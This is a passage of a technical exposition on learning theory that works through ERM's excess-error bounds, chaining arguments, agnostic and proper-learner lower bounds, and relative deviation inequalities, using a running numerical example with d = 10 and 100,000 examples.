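Since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b², a sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough. This is the classical sample complexity of ERM in the agnostic setting. In the running example, the confidence term contributes only 0.009 to the excess error.

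### Who removed the logarithm

Recent papers credit different work with removing the last logarithm from ERM's worst-case bound. Hanneke and colleagues credit Haussler's 1992 work. According to Ben-David and colleagues, Haussler's bound still had a factor of log(1/ε), which sharper techniques later removed, most notably Talagrand's chaining bounds of 1994.

The 1992 theorem itself settles the point in favour of Ben-David and colleagues. For rules with two labels, it requires

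(64/ε²)(2d log(16e/ε) + log(8/δ))

examples to keep every gap below ε. Its proof applies the union bound to a single cover at a distance proportional to ε, which is why the logarithm remains. Talagrand (1994), in *Sharper Bounds for Gaussian and Empirical Processes*, gave near-optimal bounds on the probability that the largest deviation of a sum over n examples exceeds M√n. Divided by n, this is a gap of M/√n, with no logarithm of n.

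Haussler contributed the sharp packing bound in a separate paper, which may be why he is credited with the whole result. But the order √(d/n) does not depend on that bound. Mathiasen and colleagues point out that Dudley's older covering bound, combined with chaining, gives the same result up to a constant. The extra logarithm in Dudley's bound adds only a term of order d log log(1/u) to the logarithm of the covering number, so the integral remains finite. The series of covers removes the logarithmic factor from ERM's guarantee, and the packing bound mainly improves the constants.

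### What the improvement is worth

Whether removing the logarithm helps at a realistic sample size depends on the constants. Mathiasen and colleagues use the bound R ≤ 60 √(d/n), which they obtain by tracking the constants in a chaining argument from a book by Devroye and Lugosi. In the running case √(d/n) is 0.01, so this bound is 0.60, and adding the confidence term gives a bound of 0.61 on ERM's excess error. Sutherland's bound, which has the logarithm, gives 0.054. The logarithm grows so slowly that the bound with the constant 60 is smaller only beyond about 10⁷⁸² examples.

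The constant of 60 can be made much smaller. The levels in the table add up to 0.122, which corresponds to a constant of about 12 for d = 10. Even with this smaller constant, the break-even point is around 10³³ examples.

Halving the distance at each level makes the calculation tidy but is wasteful, because the proof pays separately for many levels whose covers have similar logarithms. It is better to begin with a fairly fine cover and then take large steps. Subtracting 1/2 from every aᵢ(h) shifts all the sums by the same amount, which is zero on average, and leaves coefficients of ±1/2, so that s = 1/2. Apply the union bound directly to a cover at distance 1/20, whose members come within 0.25% disagreement of every rule. Then make each further cover ten times finer than the last. With Haussler's bound for the sizes of the covers, the average largest gap for d = 10 is at most

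4.6 √(d/n),

and the same chain gives a constant below 5 for every d.

At n = 100,000 this makes the average largest gap at most 0.046, compared with 0.045 from the union bound, and both approaches limit ERM's excess error to about 0.054. The chaining bound is smaller from about 130,000 examples onwards. Its advantage grows slowly, as shown by the sample sizes that the two bounds require at δ = 0.05.

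| Excess error ε | Union bound over labellings | Chaining with larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 million | 3.0 million |
| 0.001 | 490 million | 300 million |
| 0.000001 | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ |

With the logarithm, the bound requires about a quarter more examples for an excess error of one percentage point, and less than three times as many even for an excess error of one in a million. Removing it determines the order of ERM's guarantee, but would rarely change how much data anyone decides to collect.

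The constants may be improvable, but the example with repeated points shows that no bound on R valid for every sample can have a constant below about 0.8. For d = 10, this leaves a gap of nearly a factor of six. *Bounding the Expectation of the Supremum of an Empirical Process* (2014) derives bounds with explicit constants for VC-type classes, which hold for independent examples even if their distributions differ. These bounds also use a limit on the variance of the functions in the class. For ERM, such a limit is available when the best rule is accurate, because the mistakes of a rule with true error p have variance p(1 − p). A chain restricted to low-error rules can use this limit, but the worst-case bound can't because it covers the whole class, including rules that are wrong half the time.

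## Why can no learner do better in the worst case?

The chaining bound limits ERM's excess error to order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), but another learner might need fewer examples. The usual way to rule this out is to draw a distribution at random from a finite family and show that any learner's average excess error over the family is large. The learner's excess error must then be at least that large on some distribution in the family.

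### Telling two coins apart

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability (1 + b)/2 or (1 − b)/2, each equally likely beforehand. Someone who knows b sees m tosses and has to guess which probability is the true one. Anthony and Bartlett show that no strategy beats choosing the side that came up more often, because any sequence with more heads than tails is more probable if the coin favours heads.

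With b = 0.02 and 2,500 tosses, the expected number of heads is either 1,275 or 1,225, and the standard deviation is 25. The majority outcome is therefore the coin's less likely side about 16% of the time. In general, for m tosses, the expected count is bm/2 from the halfway mark and the standard deviation is about √m/2. Their ratio is b√m, so reliably identifying the more likely side takes well over 1/b² tosses.

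### One coin for each of d points

Let x be uniform over d points that H shatters. For each point, an independent fair coin toss decides whether the label is +1 with probability (1 + b)/2 or (1 − b)/2. This gives 2^d possible distributions. The best rule predicts the more likely label at every point, and H contains such a rule because it shatters the points. Its error is τ = (1 − b)/2. A rule that predicts the less likely label at k of the d points has excess error bk/d.

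Each point appears in about n/d of the examples, and the labels at one point carry no information about the direction at another. The learner therefore faces d separate coin problems with about n/d tosses each. If b is very small, the learner gets many directions wrong but each mistake costs little. If b is large, mistakes are expensive but rare. The average excess error is largest when b is about 0.75 √(d/n). The learner then gets about 23% of the points wrong, and its average excess error is about

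0.17 √(d/n).

In the running case of d = 10 and n = 100,000, each point has about 10,000 labels, b is 0.0075 and the average excess error is 0.0017.

Audibert (2009), in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*, proved a lower bound of √(d/n)/6 on the average excess error. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* establishes that, for the class of all labellings of d points, the exact limiting constant as n/d grows is 0.16997, which is within 2% of Audibert's 1/6. ERM attains this constant however it breaks ties, so for that class it is asymptotically optimal even in its constant. For richer classes of the same dimension, the best constant from the chaining argument was 4.6, which leaves a factor of 27 between the upper and lower bounds.

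A PAC guarantee permits large errors if their probability is below δ, but rare errors alone can't produce a large average here, because the fraction of wrong points is never more than 1. If the fraction averages 0.226, it exceeds half that value with probability at least 0.12, and the excess error is then above 0.085 √(d/n). So for any δ below 0.12, keeping the excess error within ε requires on the order of d/ε² examples.

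The reference result is Theorem 5.2 in Anthony and Bartlett's book. It states that every learner needs at least

n ≥ d/(320ε²)

examples when ε and δ are both below 1/64. The running value δ = 0.05 is outside that range, but *Exact Lower Bounds* extends the result to failure probabilities up to 0.238 with the same constant, provided that n is at least 12.8d. With 100,000 examples and d = 10, every learner thus has some distribution on which its excess error exceeds 0.00056 with probability at least 0.238.

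### Why more freedom doesn't help

Improper learners have no advantage on these distributions. Only the d shattered points occur, and H contains every labelling of them, so any rule a learner outputs makes the same predictions on those points as some rule in H. By contrast, in the earlier class of rules that assign −1 to exactly d of u points, the rule that assigns +1 everywhere was better than any rule in the class. Hanneke and colleagues accordingly cite Anthony and Bartlett's theorem as a bound on improper learners too.

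The same proof works even if the learner knows the d points, their probabilities and the value of b, since only the directions have to be unknown. Random choices by the learner don't help either, because the average over the family is large for each outcome of those choices and so is large overall.

The bound allows the hard distribution to change with n. If b stays at 0.0075 while the sample grows from 100,000 to a million, the majority rule's average excess error falls from 0.0017 to about 0.00007, a factor of about 26. The worst-case rate falls only by a factor of √10, or about 3.

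### The cost of confidence

The remaining term, log(1/δ)/ε², comes from a single point where two rules in H disagree. Suppose all the probability is on that point and its label is a coin flip with bias b, slightly above ε. Predicting the less likely label gives an excess error of b, which is more than the allowed ε. The learner must therefore identify the more likely label with a failure probability of at most δ, whichever label that is.

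How much evidence this takes can be measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of an observation's probabilities under two distributions. For one label it is b log((1 + b)/(1 − b)), or about 2b², and for n independent labels it is n times as large. The learner's answer is a single bit computed from those labels, and processing data can't increase the divergence. An answer that is right with probability 1 − δ under both coins has a divergence of at least (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ). Hence, for small b,

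n ≥ (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ)/(2b²), approximately.

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 13,000 examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* uses the same argument with b = 2ε and obtains the simpler condition n ≥ (3/50) log(1/δ)/ε².

A learner must handle both the single coin and the d coins, so it needs at least the larger of the two numbers of examples, which is at least half their sum. This gives a lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², the same order as ERM's guarantee. The constants still differ greatly. In the same case, the chaining bound requires 3.0 million examples.

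### Do the labels have to be random?

In the d-coin construction, the same x appears with both labels. For some classes, the problem becomes much easier if each x always has the same label. If H consists of all labellings of d points, for example, some rule in H then matches every label, so the setting becomes realizable.

Thresholds on a line are different. If we fix the labels of a trillion points in advance by tossing a slightly biased coin for each, the labels in a sample of 100,000 look exactly like fresh coin tosses, because the sample will almost never contain the same point twice. The learner still has to find out which label is more common. Whether the log(1/δ)/ε² term remains without noise depends on the diameter of the class, the largest number of points on which two of its rules disagree. The term remains when the diameter is infinite, as it is for thresholds.

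Ben-David and colleagues proved that, for fixed d and δ, about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough to learn a class with finite diameter K, up to logarithmic factors, and that some classes need that many. Their learner combines ERM with memorising the labels in the sample. The bound improves on 1/ε² only when ε is smaller than about K^(−1/3), so a class with a very large diameter offers no saving over the noisy case at any practical accuracy.

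### A lower bound that depends on the best error

In the running case, the best rule for the d coins has an error of 0.496, so it is hardly better than guessing. The construction limits the error guarantee any learner can have when τ can take any value, but it doesn't show how well a learner could do when the best rule errs on only 1% of examples.

Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, answered this by diluting the noise. Choose d shattered points again, but spread only a probability q over d − 1 of them, as coins with bias b. The last point has the remaining probability 1 − q and a label that never varies. The best rule errs only on the noisy points, so

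τ = q(1 − b)/2.

For small b, q is about 2τ. Roughly 2τn examples fall on the noisy points, and the others say nothing about the directions of the coins. Among the noisy examples, the earlier argument gives an average excess error of about 0.17 √((d − 1)/(2τn)). These examples make up only a fraction 2τ of all new ones, so the overall figure is

2τ × 0.17 √((d − 1)/(2τn)) = 0.24 √(τ(d − 1)/n).

A smaller τ gives the learner fewer useful labels, which multiplies the excess error by 1/√τ. But it also reduces the weight of mistakes on the noisy points by a factor of τ, so the excess error scales as √τ overall. With τ = 0.01, about 2,000 of the 100,000 examples fall on nine noisy points, about 220 on each. The average excess error is about 0.00023, a seventh of its value for d coins without dilution.

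For τ up to 1/4, Devroye and Lugosi's theorem gives a lower bound of this order when n is at least 2(d − 1)/τ, which is 1,800 in the running case. With fewer examples, each noisy point has about four labels or fewer, and their lower bound is of order d/n, as it is when the best rule makes no mistakes.

### The part that remains when τ = 0

If some rule in H is perfect, a single label settles a point for good, and the learner can go wrong only on points it has not seen. Give d − 1 shattered points a probability of 1/n each, with unknown but fixed labels, and put the rest on one further point. A sample of n examples misses any given rare point with probability about 1/e, and the learner can then only guess its label. On average its error is at least about

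(d − 1)/(2en),

or 0.000017 in the running case. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant turned this kind of construction into a high-probability bound in 1989, with a sample size of at least (d − 1)/(32ε). Devroye and Lugosi improved the constant 32 to 12 and the range of δ to 1/20 or less, which just includes the running value.

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* explains the difference between 1/ε and 1/ε² by counting information. In both settings the learner has to get the labels of about three quarters of the d points right, which takes a number of bits proportional to d. In the realizable construction, the rare points have a total probability of 4ε and an example from one of them gives one bit, so at ε = 0.01 an example gives 0.04 bits on average. In the agnostic construction, every example comes from a useful point, but at the same ε its label agrees with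 the best rule only 52% of the time and gives about 0.0012 bits. The information per example is proportional to ε in the realizable setting and to ε² in the agnostic setting.

The confidence terms come from similar constructions with two candidates. For τ = 0, let two rules disagree only at a point of probability 0.00003. A sample of 100,000 examples misses that point about one time in twenty, and no learner can then tell which rule is right. In general this gives an excess error of order log(1/δ)/n. For τ > 0, let all the noisy points flip direction together, so that the learner must identify a single coin from about 2τn tosses. Devroye and Lugosi prove that, for ε ≤ τ ≤ 1/4, this requires

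n ≥ (τ/(4ε²)) log(1/(4δ)).

With τ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000, the learner therefore has an excess error of at least 0.0002 with probability at least 0.05 on some distribution.

### The combined bound

Together, the four terms give the order that the first section used as its target:

√(τ(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n.

Mathiasen and colleagues state that every learner, including randomised and improper ones, has at least a constant multiple of this excess error with probability at least δ, on some class and distribution with the given d and τ. They add that Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi do not give the lower bound in this exact form, so it has to be assembled from their separate constructions.

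The missing step is to get from the average excess error to the probability of a large one. Devroye and Lugosi's 1995 paper does this using only the fact that an excess error is at most 1. For an average of 0.00023, that argument guarantees only a probability of about 0.0001 that the excess error is large, which is too small to be useful for δ = 0.05. But mistakes on the noisy points can add at most qb to the error, or about 0.001 in this example. The average is a substantial fraction of that maximum, so the reasoning used for the d coins again gives a probability of at least 0.12.

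The table evaluates the combined bound for d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, with all constants set to 1. The last column gives the corresponding number of examples for an excess error of 0.001.

| Best error τ | Square-root term | Term in 1/n | Lower bound on excess error | Examples for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0081 | 0.00013 | 0.0082 | 6.5 million |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.00013 | 0.0013 | 143,000 |
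| 0 | 0 | 0.00013 | 0.00013 | 13,000 |

The first row describes values of τ just below 0.5. Devroye and Lugosi note that when τ is exactly 0.5, a learner that guesses at random has no excess error.

The two terms are equal when τ = (d + log(1/δ))/n. Here that is 0.00013, which means the best rule makes about 13 mistakes on the sample of 100,000. If the best rule makes fewer, the lower bound is of the same order as in the realizable setting, so a few wrong labels need not make learning much harder than having none.

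## How does ERM's excess error shrink when the best rule is accurate?

In the running case of d = 10 and n = 100,000, the worst-case rate √(d/n) is 0.01. If the best rule errs on 1% of new examples, the leading term of the lower bound, √(τd/n), is only 0.001. Both figures set constants to 1 and leave out δ. Most of this tenfold difference comes from the worst-case bound, which also has to cover distributions on which the best rule hardly beats guessing and so can overstate ERM's excess error on easier ones. A closer analysis of ERM lowers its guarantee to about 0.003, which is within logarithmic factors of the lower bound. ERM may also do somewhat worse than another learner would.

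### Accurate rules fluctuate less

A rule with true error p makes np mistakes on average in a sample of n, with variance np(1 − p), which is at most np. Its sample error therefore differs from p by about √(p/n) or less. With 100,000 examples, the number of mistakes has a standard deviation of 158 for a rule that guesses and 31 for a rule with an error of 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound for both rules, because it uses only the fact that each example adds either 0 or 1 to the count.

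Bernstein's inequality uses the variance too. For a fixed rule h with true error p,

Pr[er(h) − er_S(h) > t] ≤ exp(−nt²/(2p + 2t/3)),

and the same bound holds for deviations in the other direction. When t is small compared with p, the exponent is close to −nt²/(2p), whereas Hoeffding's inequality has −2nt² whatever p is. Solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

er(h) − er_S(h) ≤ √(2p log(1/δ)/n) + 2 log(1/δ)/(3n).

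The second term matters for rules that make only a few mistakes on a typical sample. For h* in the running case, the gap in either direction is at most 0.0009 with probability 0.95, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 0.0043.

The gain is much larger for the rules that compete with h*. A rule with an error of 0.02 is expected to make 2,000 mistakes on the sample, and ERM prefers it to h* only if it makes about 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of this at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁹, and Bernstein's at no more than about 10⁻⁹³. Suppose H contains 10⁴⁷ such rules, roughly the number of labellings that the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows on 200,000 points. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then give no guarantee. With Bernstein's inequality, the probability that any of these rules makes so few mistakes is still below 10⁻⁴⁵.

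### Measuring each gap against the rule's own error

An infinite class needs a uniform version of this bound, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis published one in 1974. The idea is to divide each rule's gap by √er(h) before taking the maximum, so that inaccurate rules may have larger gaps than accurate ones. Such results are known as relative deviation bounds. Anthony and Shawe-Taylor gave the classical form in 1993:

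Pr[some h has er(h) − er_S(h) > t√er(h)] ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−nt²/4),

where G is again the growth function.

The proof again uses a ghost sample and random swaps. Suppose h has a gap above t√er(h) on S. With probability at least 1/4, h makes at least its expected number of mistakes on the ghost sample S′. Let K be the number of mistakes that h makes on S and S′ together. A little algebra shows that S′ then contains over t√(nK/2) more of these mistakes than S does. Under random swaps, only pairs with exactly one mistake can affect this difference, and there are at most K of them. Hoeffding's inequality for K coin tosses bounds the probability of so uneven a split by

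exp(−(t√(nK/2))²/(2K)) = exp(−nt²/4).

K cancels, so the same bound applies to accurate and inaccurate rules, and the union bound over labellings works as before.

In the earlier example with 1,000 mistakes on S and 6,000 on S′, leaving out the pairs without a mistake lowers the bound on the probability from about 10⁻⁵⁴ to about 10⁻⁷⁷⁵.

With L = log(4G(2n)/δ), the relative bound implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

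er(h) ≤ er_S(h) + √(4L er(h)/n).

The true error appears on both sides. To isolate it, use the fact that x ≤ a + √(bx) implies x ≤ a + b + √(ab). For ERM's rule ĥ, take a = er_S(ĥ) and b = 4L/n. Since er_S(ĥ) is at most er_S(h*), which Bernstein's inequality places close to τ, ERM's excess error is at most of order

√(τ(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n) + (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n.

This version already has usable constants. In the running case, with δ/2 for each inequality, h* errs on at most 1.09% of the sample, and solving the quadratic exactly bounds ERM's excess error by 0.0106, compared with 0.054 from the best worst-case bounds. *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (Portier, 2026) reduces the factor 4 in front of G(2n) to 3/2. The 4 comes from requiring h to make at least its expected number of mistakes on the ghost sample, a step that Portier's proof avoids by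 using convexity. Because the factor is inside a logarithm, this only lowers the bound from 0.0106 to 0.0105.

Portier also gives a form of the bound that uses only the sample error, so a learner can compute it after training without knowing τ. With probability 0.95, a rule with 1,000 mistakes on the 100,000 training examples has a true error of at most 0.021. For a rule with no training mistakes, a separate argument in the same paper gives a bound of 0.0016. If h makes K mistakes on the double sample, random swaps put all of them into S′ with probability at most 2^(−K). Because this probability halves with each further mistake, a rule with no training mistakes has a true error of order 1/n, up to the logarithm, instead of 1/√n.

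### Chaining over accurate rules

The relative bound still has log(n/d) in both terms because its proof takes a union bound over all labellings. We can again use chaining to exploit the similarity between rules. The previous chain included rules regardless of their error, and restricting it to accurate rules makes its links shorter.

Each rule h has a list of mistakes on the sample, with aᵢ = 1 where h errs and 0 elsewhere. The list of all zeros contributes nothing to the random sum, so the chain can start there. A rule that errs on a fraction r of the sample lies at distance √r from this start. Rules that err on at most 1% of the sample therefore all lie within 0.1 of it, which makes the covers at distances 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 unnecessary. Those levels contributed 0.101 of the total of 0.122 in the earlier calculation, so the bound on the average largest gap for these rules is 0.021.

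In general, the integral over covering numbers now runs from 0 to √τ instead of from 0 to 1. Haussler's packing bound, together with the inequality between the average of a square root and the square root of the average, gives

∫₀^√τ √(2d log(2e/u)) du ≤ √(τd(log(1/τ) + 5.4)).

Dividing by √n gives a gap of order √(τd log(1/τ)/n) when τ is small. Setting τ = 1 recovers the earlier value of 2.32√d.

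The new logarithm comes from the average of log(1/u) over the range of integration. This average is 1 between 0 and 1, but 1 + ½ log(1/τ) between 0 and √τ, because the shorter range excludes the coarse distances, where covers are small. When τ is a constant such as 1/4, the logarithm is also constant, and the result has the same order as the worst-case rate. At τ = 0.01, the integral is 7.3 times smaller than at τ = 1, whereas the factor √τ alone would make it ten times smaller.

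The class of rules that assign −1 to exactly 10 of 1,000 points shows why even the coarsest useful cover may have to be large. When the points are equally likely and every true label is +1, all the rules have an error of 0.01, so restricting attention to rules with that error excludes none of them. Two rules picked at random share only 0.1 of their ten minus signs on average, so they usually disagree on nearly 2% of the points, which is the maximum for two rules with that error. The logarithm of the number of rules is 54, close to d log(1/τ) + d, which is 56.

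### From a chain to a guarantee for every rule

Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, use this kind of chaining to prove a uniform Bernstein inequality that improves on the 1974 result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis by a logarithmic factor. Three further steps turn the integral into a bound that holds for all rules at once, whatever their errors.

The chain's length depends on sample errors, but only true errors are fixed in advance. Rules with true error at most r can have sample errors above r, and the excess is at most the largest gap, which is what the proof is trying to bound. Let W be the average of that largest gap. Chaining then gives an inequality of the form

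W ≤ C√((r + W)d log(1/r)/n),

where C again stands for a constant that may change from line to line. Solving for W as before gives a bound of order √(rd log(1/r)/n) + d log(1/r)/n. The second term is the price of not knowing how far the sample errors exceed r.

The next step is to show that the largest gap stays close to its average. McDiarmid's inequality would add √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), or about 0.004 in the running case, even if every rule under consideration had a tiny error. That term alone is larger than the guarantee to be proved. Hanneke and Xu instead use Bousquet's 2002 inequality, whose main term depends on the variance. For rules with error at most r, it adds terms of order √(r log(1/δ)/n) and log(1/δ)/n. In the running case, the first term is about 0.0008, including its constant of √2.

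Finally, the proof divides the rules into slices by size, halving r from one slice to the next until it reaches d/n. With n/d = 10,000, this takes about 14 slices. The proof gives the i-th slice a failure probability of δ/2^i, so the probabilities add up to at most δ. This replaces log(1/δ) with log(1/δ) + i log 2. The added i log 2 is about log(1/r), which the term d log(1/r) absorbs. In the last slice r is about d/n, so log(1/r) is about log(n/d), which is why the second term still contains a logarithm of the sample size.

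Hanneke and Xu apply this argument to pairs of rules, with r as the probability that the two disagree. The inequality is then more precise than a bound in terms of errors, because a rule whose error is near τ disagrees with h* on at most about a fraction 2τ of new examples and may disagree on far fewer.

### The first-order theorem for ERM

Hanneke and colleagues state the result for single rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in H satisfies

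|er(h) − er_S(h)| ≤ C√(er(h)(d log(1/er(h)) + log(1/δ))/n) + C(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n.

They derive it from Li, Long and Srinivasan (2001), in *Improved Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Learning*, who used a variant of a relative error proposed by Haussler and Pollard. For a rule h it is

|er_S(h) − er(h)|/(er_S(h) + er(h) + ν),

where ν > 0 keeps the ratio from becoming large when both errors are tiny. A sample of order (d log(1/ν) + log(1/δ))/(α²ν) makes this ratio at most α for all rules simultaneously. For rules with error near ν, the gap is then of order αν. Solving the sample-size formula for α and multiplying by ν gives the square-root term in the theorem. Once ν is as small as (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n, α is a constant and the gap is of order ν itself, which is the second term.

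Li and colleagues proved that their sample size is within a constant factor of the best possible for estimating the errors of all rules. That task is harder than finding one good rule, so the result does not by itself imply that ERM needs as many examples.

To obtain ERM's guarantee, write p for the true error of ĥ. Since ĥ makes no more mistakes on S than h* does,

p ≤ τ + |er_S(h*) − τ| + |p − er_S(ĥ)|.

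Bernstein's inequality bounds the middle term by order √(τ log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/n, with no dependence on d. The uniform bound applies to the last term, but it depends on the unknown p. If p is below d/n, the excess error is already smaller than the second term of the theorem. Otherwise log(1/p) is at most log(n/d), and it is also at most log(1/τ) because p ≥ τ. Substituting log(1/τ) under the square root leaves an inequality of the form x ≤ a + √(bx), with x = p and

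b = C²(d log(1/τ) + log(1/δ))/n.

As before, x is at most a + b + √(ab). The part of a that matters inside the last root is τ, which gives √(τb). The remaining terms are of the same order as those already in the bound, provided that b uses log(n/d) when this is smaller than log(1/τ). The result is the first-order theorem for ERM:

excess error ≤ C√(τ(d log(1/τ) + log(1/δ))/n) + C(d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/n.

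When τ = 0, the first term is zero. ERM needs to know neither τ nor δ for this guarantee.

In terms of sample complexity, the square-root term is at most ε when n is of order τ(d log(1/τ) + log(1/δ))/ε². The second term requires n of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, by the same device that removed n from the right-hand side of the classical bound. It is therefore enough to have a sample of order

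τ(d log(1/τ) + log(1/δ))/ε² + (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

With constants set to 1, τ = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, the two parts are about 491,000 and 72,000 examples, or 563,000 in total. For the same values, the worst-case formula gives 13 million and the lower bound is 143,000. Knowing that some rule in the class is 99% accurate thus reduces the number of examples that ERM's guarantee requires by a factor of 23, to about four times the lower bound.

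### How the three rates compare

If we set constants to 1 and leave out the terms in δ, the worst-case rate in the running case is 0.01. In the first-order theorem, the square-root term is √(τd log(1/τ)/n), or about 0.0021, and the second term is d log(n/d)/n, or about 0.0009. Mathiasen and colleagues compare ERM's bound with the best possible rate and find an extra factor of √log(1/τ) in the part of the first term that depends on d, and an extra factor of log(n/d) in the corresponding part of the second. Without these factors, the terms are 0.001 and 0.0001.

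The totals are 0.0100, 0.0031 and 0.0011. So the first-order theorem allows ERM to make 31% more mistakes than the best rule, and the best possible rate allows 11% more.

Much of this improvement doesn't need chaining. The plain relative bound has a first term of √(τd log(n/d)/n), which is 0.0030 here. Chaining replaces log(n/d) with log(1/τ). Since n/d is 10,000 and 1/τ is 100, this reduces the term by a factor of √2, to 0.0021. A full chain may lose more than that in its constants. *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* credits Audibert with showing that chaining relative bounds removes the logarithm of the sample size, but takes only one step of the chain to keep the constants small. This leaves a factor of log log n, which grows only from 2.4 for a hundred thousand examples to 3.1 for ten billion.

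The balance between ERM's two terms changes as the best rule improves. The table keeps d = 10 and n = 100,000.

| Best error τ | Worst-case rate | ERM, square-root term | ERM, second term | Best possible rate | ERM's total ÷ best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.0059 | 0.0009 | 0.0051 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.0033 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0021 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 2.8 |
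| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0008 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 6.1 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

At τ = 0.25, ERM's guarantee is close to the best possible rate. As τ falls, the square-root term shrinks slightly more slowly than √τ, while the second term stays constant. The two terms are equal at τ ≈ 0.0013, when the best rule makes about 130 mistakes on the sample. Below that point, a more accurate best rule improves ERM's guarantee very little. Reducing τ from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the guarantee only from 0.0018 to 0.0012, whereas the best possible rate falls by half.

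For a fixed τ > 0, more data eventually removes the effect of the log(n/d) factor in the second term, but not that of the log(1/τ) factor in the square-root term. This is because the second term falls almost like 1/n and the square-root term only like 1/√n. At τ = 0.01, the square-root term is the larger one from about 10,500 examples onwards. With a very large sample, the ratio in the last column falls from 2.8 towards √log(1/τ), which is 2.1, but no lower.

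An upper bound can't show whether these factors are unavoidable for ERM or come only from the proof. At τ = 0, the log(n/d) factor is known to be unavoidable, because on some classes every proper learner's error includes it. For positive τ, Hanneke and colleagues proved that the √log(1/τ) factor is also unavoidable for ERM.

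## Why must ERM lose a logarithmic factor when the best rule is accurate?

Hanneke and colleagues proved that, on some classes, the √log(1/τ) factor affects every learner that has to output a rule from H, not just ERM. Such a learner may be unable to avoid all mistakes, so it has to choose where to make them, and the sample can easily mislead it about where they would add least to its error.

### The lower bound for proper learners

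The theorem holds for some constant C, every VC dimension d, every sample size n and every τ in the range

C d log(n/d)/n ≤ τ ≤ 1/C.

For any such values there is a class H of VC dimension d with the following property. For every proper learner there is a distribution D such that

- some rule in H has true error τ;
- with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, the learner's rule has a true error of at least τ + c√(τd log(1/τ)/n), where c > 0 is another constant.

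The class is chosen before the learner, so a single class is hard for all proper learners at the given n and τ. The distribution is chosen last and must depend on the learner, because a learner that always outputs the same rule from H has no excess error on distributions where that rule is best.

Since 1/16 = 0.0625 is larger than the running value δ = 0.05, no proper learner can guarantee an excess error of smaller order at that δ. A proper learner needs on the order of τd log(1/τ)/ε² examples for an excess error of ε. With constants set to 1, this is about 460,000 examples for d = 10, τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, compared with 100,000 without the logarithm.

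### Choosing where to be wrong

The proof uses the class of rules that assign −1 to exactly d of u points, here with u about d/τ. Every true label is again +1, so each rule errs only on the d points it labels −1.

If all u points were equally likely, all the rules would have the same error and a proper learner could not go wrong. Hanneke and colleagues therefore make d of the points slightly lighter than the rest. Each light point has probability (1 − α)/u, and the other u − d points, the ordinary ones, share the remaining probability equally, which gives each of them slightly more than 1/u. The best rule assigns −1 to the light points, so

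τ = (1 − α)d/u.

Each minus sign that a learner puts on an ordinary point instead of a light one adds at least α/u to its error.

The learner doesn't know which points are light. Even if it knows u, α and that every label is +1, it still has to pick d points to misclassify, and its only evidence is how often each point appears in the sample. Each appearance of a point multiplies the odds that it is light by slightly less than 1 − α. So if every set of d points is equally likely a priori to be the light set, the best choice is the d points that appear least often.

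ERM makes this choice because the number of mistakes a rule makes on the sample is the number of times its d points appear there. So no proper learner does better than ERM on average over the possible light sets.

### Why the lowest counts are misleading

An ordinary point appears about n/u times, with a standard deviation of about √(n/u). A light point appears about αn/u fewer times on average. A difference of a few standard deviations would be enough to tell one light point from one ordinary point. But the learner has to find d light points among u, and when there are many ordinary points, the lowest of their counts are far below average. The lowest of N independent normal quantities typically lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations below the mean. There are about u/d ordinary points for each light one, and u/d is about 1/τ, which gives the log(1/τ) factor.

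To make this precise, the proof first shows that few light points have extremely low counts. The variance of a count is at most its mean, so by Chebyshev's inequality, each light point has probability at most 1/64 of having a count that is below its mean by more than eight times the square root of that mean. On average, at most d/64 light points have counts this low. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be many times its average, then shows that the probability of having more than d/4 such points is at most 1/16.

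For the ordinary points, the proof needs an inequality in the other direction, one that guarantees large deviations instead of ruling them out. Klein and Young supplied one. A count with mean μ falls to (1 − s)μ or below with probability at least exp(−9μs²), provided that s is between √(3/μ) and 1/2. Here μ is about n/u. Taking

s = √(log(2u/d)/μ)/6

makes this probability at least (d/(2u))^(1/4), which is much larger than d/u when u/d is large. On average, at least d ordinary points therefore have counts this low. An example at one point cannot also be at another, so low counts at different points are negatively correlated, and this limits how much the number of low counts can vary. It follows that at least d/2 ordinary points have such low counts with probability at least 1/8.

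With probability at least 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16, the sample therefore has at least d/2 very low ordinary counts and at most d/4 very low light ones. These ordinary counts fall short of their mean by sμ, which is of order √((n/u) log(u/d)). If this shortfall exceeds the difference between the two means plus the allowance of eight standard deviations, the d lowest counts include at least d/2 ordinary points, and ERM misplaces at least half of its minus signs.

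### How much lighter the light points should be

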